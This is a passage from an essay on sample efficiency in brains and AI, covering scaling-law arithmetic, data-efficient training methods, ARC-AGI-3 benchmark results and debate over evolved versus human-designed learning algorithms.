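Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's driving lessons with a company's whole data collection. He argues instead that no existing algorithm could learn to drive from 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds followed by 30 hours at the wheel of a real car. If one could, somebody would have done it, because it would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. He concludes that the brain can do something no existing algorithm can, even with the same data.

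Knoche replies that the necessary network might be too large to run in a car. He gives a 60 per cent chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, but nobody has tried it.

Byrnes also doubts that imagined practice can explain human efficiency. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, played 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had played the rest "in its head", Byrnes would still consider all 40 million relevant. A person replaying a game in the mind isn't paying attention to the world, so imagined practice replaces experience rather than adding to it, and people don't have time to imagine 40 million games.

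This is a good objection to Knoche's account of the brain, but it matters less to an engineer. A computer can replay and simulate experience much faster than a person can, so these techniques could close the gap in data even if brains close it in some other way. They would need more computation, as Knoche expects most further gains in sample efficiency will.

Byrnes, by contrast, guesses that the right algorithm could train a human-level AI from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card. He thinks the view of the brain as an enormous language model is coherent but wrong, because brains keep learning throughout life and their circuits look nothing like the layers of a Transformer.

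### How much data would a larger model save?

The claim about brain size can be checked against a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs. The best known comes from the 2022 "Chinchilla" paper by Hoffmann and colleagues:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

$L$ is the model's average error when it predicts text, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, while $A$ and $B$ are constants. Computing cost is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. For a given cost, the error is lowest when

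$$0.34\,\frac{A}{N^{0.34}} = 0.28\,\frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

At that point the parameter term is about 0.82 times the data term. With unlimited parameters the parameter term disappears, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old size without raising the total error. The amount of data can then fall by a factor of

$$\left(1 + \frac{0.28}{0.34}\right)^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

Patel puts the figure at about ten, and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. Dividing a 50,000-fold gap by 8.5 leaves a gap of almost 6,000-fold, and a million-fold gap would still be more than 100,000-fold. A brain-sized network would reduce the data needed by less. Knoche compares the brain's 150 trillion synapses with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for one of the largest models. By the same formula, making a model 15 times larger would cut the data it needs by a factor of 4.2.

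The figure of 8.5 assumes that the original model balances parameters and data to minimize training compute. Companies often train smaller models on more data than that, because small models cost less to run. If a model was trained on ten times the compute-optimal amount of data for its size, unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about 29, and at a hundred times, by about 140. The exact exponents matter less, since using 0.35 and 0.37 instead of 0.34 and 0.28 changes the saving for a balanced model to about sevenfold.

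The calculation also extends the law to networks far larger than any used to fit it and treats a synapse as equal to a parameter, which is little more than a guess. Most importantly, it keeps $B$ and the exponents fixed, although these describe one type of network, one training method and one kind of data. If a better learning method halved $B$, the data term would reach the same value with only a twelfth as much data, a larger saving than unlimited parameters would bring. So the law is good evidence that size alone won't close the gap, but it can't show how much a better method would achieve or whether evolution would be the way to find one.

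### Learning more from the same data

Until recently, AI companies had little reason to look for such methods, because new text was easy to get. Knoche describes several that already work. The simplest is to repeat the data. Training on the same text four times gives nearly as good a model as training once on four times as much text.

Another method, by Yang and colleagues (2025), trains a model to write a new document from a related one, then adds the new documents to the training data. Models with up to 6 billion parameters gained up to about 60 per cent of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given. The model learns more from the same text because related documents often express the same idea in different ways, and ordinary training never compares them directly.

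Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained language models on data that contained no language. They generated sequences of grids whose cells change step by step, each sequence following its own random rule, and trained a model to predict what came next. To do this, the model had to infer each rule from the sequence so far. After 160 million tokens of these grids, the model learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model that started from scratch. It also did better than a model first trained on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

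This resembles the outer loops described earlier, since each sequence is a new task from a varied distribution and the training rewards a model for working it out quickly. The result supports the idea that practice at learning can carry over to a very different kind of data. But the training used gradient descent, and a 1.6-fold gain is tiny compared with a 50,000-fold gap.

Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training extremely large networks on small, diverse and carefully filtered datasets, with very large adjustments at each step. Gwern expects double descent, the effect on which Frank based his theory of evolution, to make such networks generalise more like people. The proposal is speculative, and the scaling law suggests that size alone would bring only part of the gain.

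### Does inefficient training matter?

Patel explains that needing vast amounts of training data is no great obstacle for an AI, because a company trains a model once and then runs it in billions of sessions. If training takes 100 trillion tokens and the model serves a billion sessions, that is 100,000 training tokens per session, about the length of a novel. A person, by contrast, could not read every public computer program before starting work as a programmer. Knoche argues that even if models always needed 100 times as much data as people, they could still take over many jobs.

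Models trained this way have also done much more than repeat their data. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which says that every network that cannot be split by removing one link has a set of loops that together use each link exactly twice. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The models' training data could not have contained these proofs, because nobody had found them yet.

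Mathematics suits the current route unusually well. A computer can check an answer with very little computation, so a model can practise on as many problems as needed. In a field where each sample is a clinical trial or a year's harvest, a model can't make up for slow learning by practising more. The question is whether skill from data-rich fields carries over to fields like these.

Work with robots offers some evidence that it does. Patel had pointed out that people learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, while AI systems still couldn't do complex tasks after millions of hours of demonstrations. Five months later, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 could control robots on tasks it had never been explicitly trained to do (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it did better than most AI systems built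 for robots.

### Learning within a task

These results are less surprising given that a model can be very poor at one kind of sample efficiency and very good at another. Efficiency in training is how little data it takes to train the model. Efficiency in context is how little data the trained model needs for a new task, with its weights fixed.

Ordinary language-model training already rewards efficient learning in context. The model predicts each token of a document in turn, and its errors are summed. If it picks up the document's subject, style or notation early, it makes fewer errors on the rest, so the summed error works much like the area under a learning curve. According to the theory of Ortega and colleagues, the best possible model would treat each document as a new task and infer as quickly as possible which task it faced. In this sense AI companies already run an outer loop for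 sample efficiency, with gradient descent in place of mutation and selection, and human writing as the task distribution.

François Chollet, whose definition of intelligence centres on efficiency, designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system learns new tasks. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. A player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the score for each level:

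$$\text{score} = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{\text{human's actions}}{\text{AI's actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

The test compares the AI with the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. An AI that needs ten times as many actions as that person scores 1 per cent, so the test rewards sample efficiency directly. It doesn't count the computation the AI uses between actions.

When the test appeared, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. Eight months later one scored 100:

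| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard test | With its reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The same November models scored 93.8 and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

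The last column shows how much memory matters. In the standard test, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the other version, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, with the older parts summarized. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts such settings as fair if they are general and open to every user. He rejects software made for the test. The Adaptive Agent's efficiency also depended on what it could remember during a task.

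ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. The model turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, planned with those rules, and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the game. This is close to the planning with a world model that Knoche thought language models lacked, although the model built its world model during the test, not in training.

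By this measure, a model that needed trillions of tokens to train can learn a new game from less experience than most people need. But developers knew the format of the games and could train on similar ones, which makes the result weaker evidence of general learning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Claude Opus 5 improved much less. It stated the hidden rules of a game with familiar mechanics before its first move, but did worse than the older Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Those tests took place in July, before models reached the highest scores, so they can't show whether later models have the same weakness.

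Smaller systems on the same kind of puzzle show how far limited data can go. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, where entries had to run cheaply, scored 24.03 per cent with the help of a great deal of synthetic data. A year later the winning score was 91.25 per cent. Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard. ARC Prize describes a more extreme case, CompressARC, which has no earlier training and learns each puzzle from that puzzle alone. People designed these systems for grid puzzles, so in Chollet's terms the systems replace experience with priors.

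Unlike people, models still lose what they learn in context when the context ends, unless somebody saves it or retrains the model. Notes and summaries let models work on one task for a long time. But the ARC-AGI tests don't measure the kind of learning that makes an employee better at a job over ten years.

### Two routes to general AI

In 2019, when large language models were still new, Clune described two ways to build general AI. On the manual path, researchers discover building blocks of intelligence, such as forms of memory, attention and planning, one by one and then combine dozens of them. On the other path, they write an AI-generating algorithm that learns as much of this as possible by itself. It would have to learn the network's architecture and the learning algorithm, and generate the environments in which its learners train.

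Clune thought the second path was somewhat more likely to succeed first, though he was very unsure. He argued from the history of machine learning, where people spent decades programming computers by hand to detect edges and textures in pictures, but from about 2012 networks that learned everything from data did better. He expected the same to happen to learning algorithms. But he expected the manual path to produce the more useful systems in the near to middle term.

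Since then, companies have combined human design with learning. People designed the architecture and the training method, but abilities that Clune listed as possible building blocks, such as planning and modelling the world, developed largely during training. People still do most of the work of making the environments. Patel describes an industry that takes in billions of dollars a year supplying expert examples and practice environments.

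Clune considered generating environments the hardest of the three problems, partly because rewarding progress toward a goal can fail to reach it. This applies directly to selection for sample efficiency. If someone tried to evolve human intelligence by giving IQ tests to bacteria and breeding from the best, every bacterium would score zero, and selection would have nothing to act on. Selecting on a score can also favor the wrong candidates. Rewarding engineers for heating food faster would never have produced the microwave oven, which came out of research on radar. Similarly, the quickest learners in an early population may not be the ancestors of the best ones. An environment generator would have to supply tasks that each generation can just manage, and keep inventing new kinds. Programs that learn by playing against themselves get opponents of the right strength automatically, but the kind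 of task never changes, so a program trained only on Go does not learn to write poetry.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes argues that people will design the learning algorithm of a general AI themselves. Automated search is the best way to produce a program that takes little compute to run and is too complicated to write by hand. A program that recognises trucks meets both conditions, because it can run thousands of times a second and must encode many details about how trucks look. A learning algorithm meets neither, because it rests on a few simple principles, such as "things are often composed of other things", and may need weeks on a supercomputer before anyone can tell how good it is.

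If a general learner takes a month to show what it can do, a search can get through only 120 generations in ten years. Running 1,000 candidates side by side doesn't add generations, and picking the best of them gives the search at most about ten bits of information per generation. After ten years it would have at most about 1,200 bits, enough to tune the settings of a human design but hardly enough to invent a new one. Byrnes expects that engineers would look at each result, work out what went wrong and run smaller tests rather than wait for the search.

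He adds that an evolved learner might run very slowly. If a network needs to sort a list, evolution may find a way to do it with thousands of multiplications, because networks compute by multiplying. A programmer could replace these with an ordinary sorting program, which is far faster, but only after understanding that the network was sorting.

Byrnes also expects the conflict between instinct and learning that appeared in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation. He thinks evolution avoided it because of the genomic bottleneck, which a search over large networks would lack unless its designer imposed one.

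### Testing Byrnes's claim

To support his argument, Byrnes wrote that people, not automated search over a space of algorithms, had invented every well-known learning algorithm. He allowed that there might be exceptions, but he knew of none that had led to the best results in the field.

That is no longer true, because DiscoRL's learning rule, which nobody wrote, scored higher on Atari than any published rule designed by people. DiscoRL also weakens the argument about compute. Its outer loop judged each change to the rule after a limited number of updates, whereas Byrnes had assumed that a search must run each learner for its whole lifetime.

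Still, DiscoRL is quite different from the kind of search he was arguing against, which would do most of the design work and produce a learner that people don't understand. People designed much of the system around DiscoRL's rule, and its outer loop used gradients, which provide far more information per run than a single score does. Judging a rule by its early effects may also fail for general learners, whose advantage could take years of experience to appear. DiscoRL shows that search can find a leading learning rule, but the claim that evolution is a poor way to find one has held up so far.

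His point about simplicity can also support the opposite conclusion. If a good learning algorithm is short, there are fewer candidates to search through than if it were complicated. AutoML-Zero rediscovered backpropagation partly for this reason. Each candidate still has to be tested, though, and longer lifetimes take more compute to test.

In-context learning is a harder case for Byrnes. He acknowledged that GPT-3, the leading language model when he wrote, was in a sense a learning algorithm that a search had found. He didn't think in-context learning would be enough for general AI, because the model could hold only a limited amount of new information before it needed retraining. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that in-context learning goes further than he expected, at least within one task.

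Language models now also make it harder to separate search from human design. In the searches by Sygkounas and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, a language model proposed the changes and selection chose among them. SOAR, a related system that won a 2025 ARC Prize award, uses a language model to propose programs that might solve a puzzle. Selection keeps the better programs, and the model then trains on the record of its search, so its later proposals improve. In these hybrids, the model's knowledge produces much of the improvement that would come from selection in an ordinary evolutionary search.

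AI systems might themselves do the engineering that Byrnes predicted. According to Patel, the AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. If the plan succeeds, capable AI will produce sample-efficient learning, and selection for sample efficiency won't have been necessary to make AI capable. Search by mutation and selection would then be one method among several, useful mainly where lifetimes are short or gradient-based methods fail.

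### Systems nobody designed

The route to general AI also affects how well people would understand the result. Clune expects an AI-generating algorithm to produce a complex machine whose workings we don't understand. Different runs might produce very different minds, with alien cultures. He sees this as a scientific opportunity, since studying many kinds of intelligence could show which features are essential. He also discusses safety and ethical concerns specific to the approach.

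Byrnes describes the same outcome as a "big black box" in which the learning algorithm and the system that decides what to reward are tangled together. If people wrote both parts, they would at least know which part sets the goals and could change it. Even so, he says he has no idea which route would make it easier to build a safe and beneficial AI. A human-designed learner can still acquire goals its designers didn't intend, and he expects that problem to be very difficult on either route.

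Today's large models are already partly opaque because nobody chose their weights one by one, but their developers know the training method and can change the data or rewards when a model behaves badly. Developers of an evolved learner might not know how experience changes it, so they couldn't easily predict how it would behave after learning something new. Sample efficiency would make this worse, since a few experiences after the last safety test could be enough to change the learner's behaviour.
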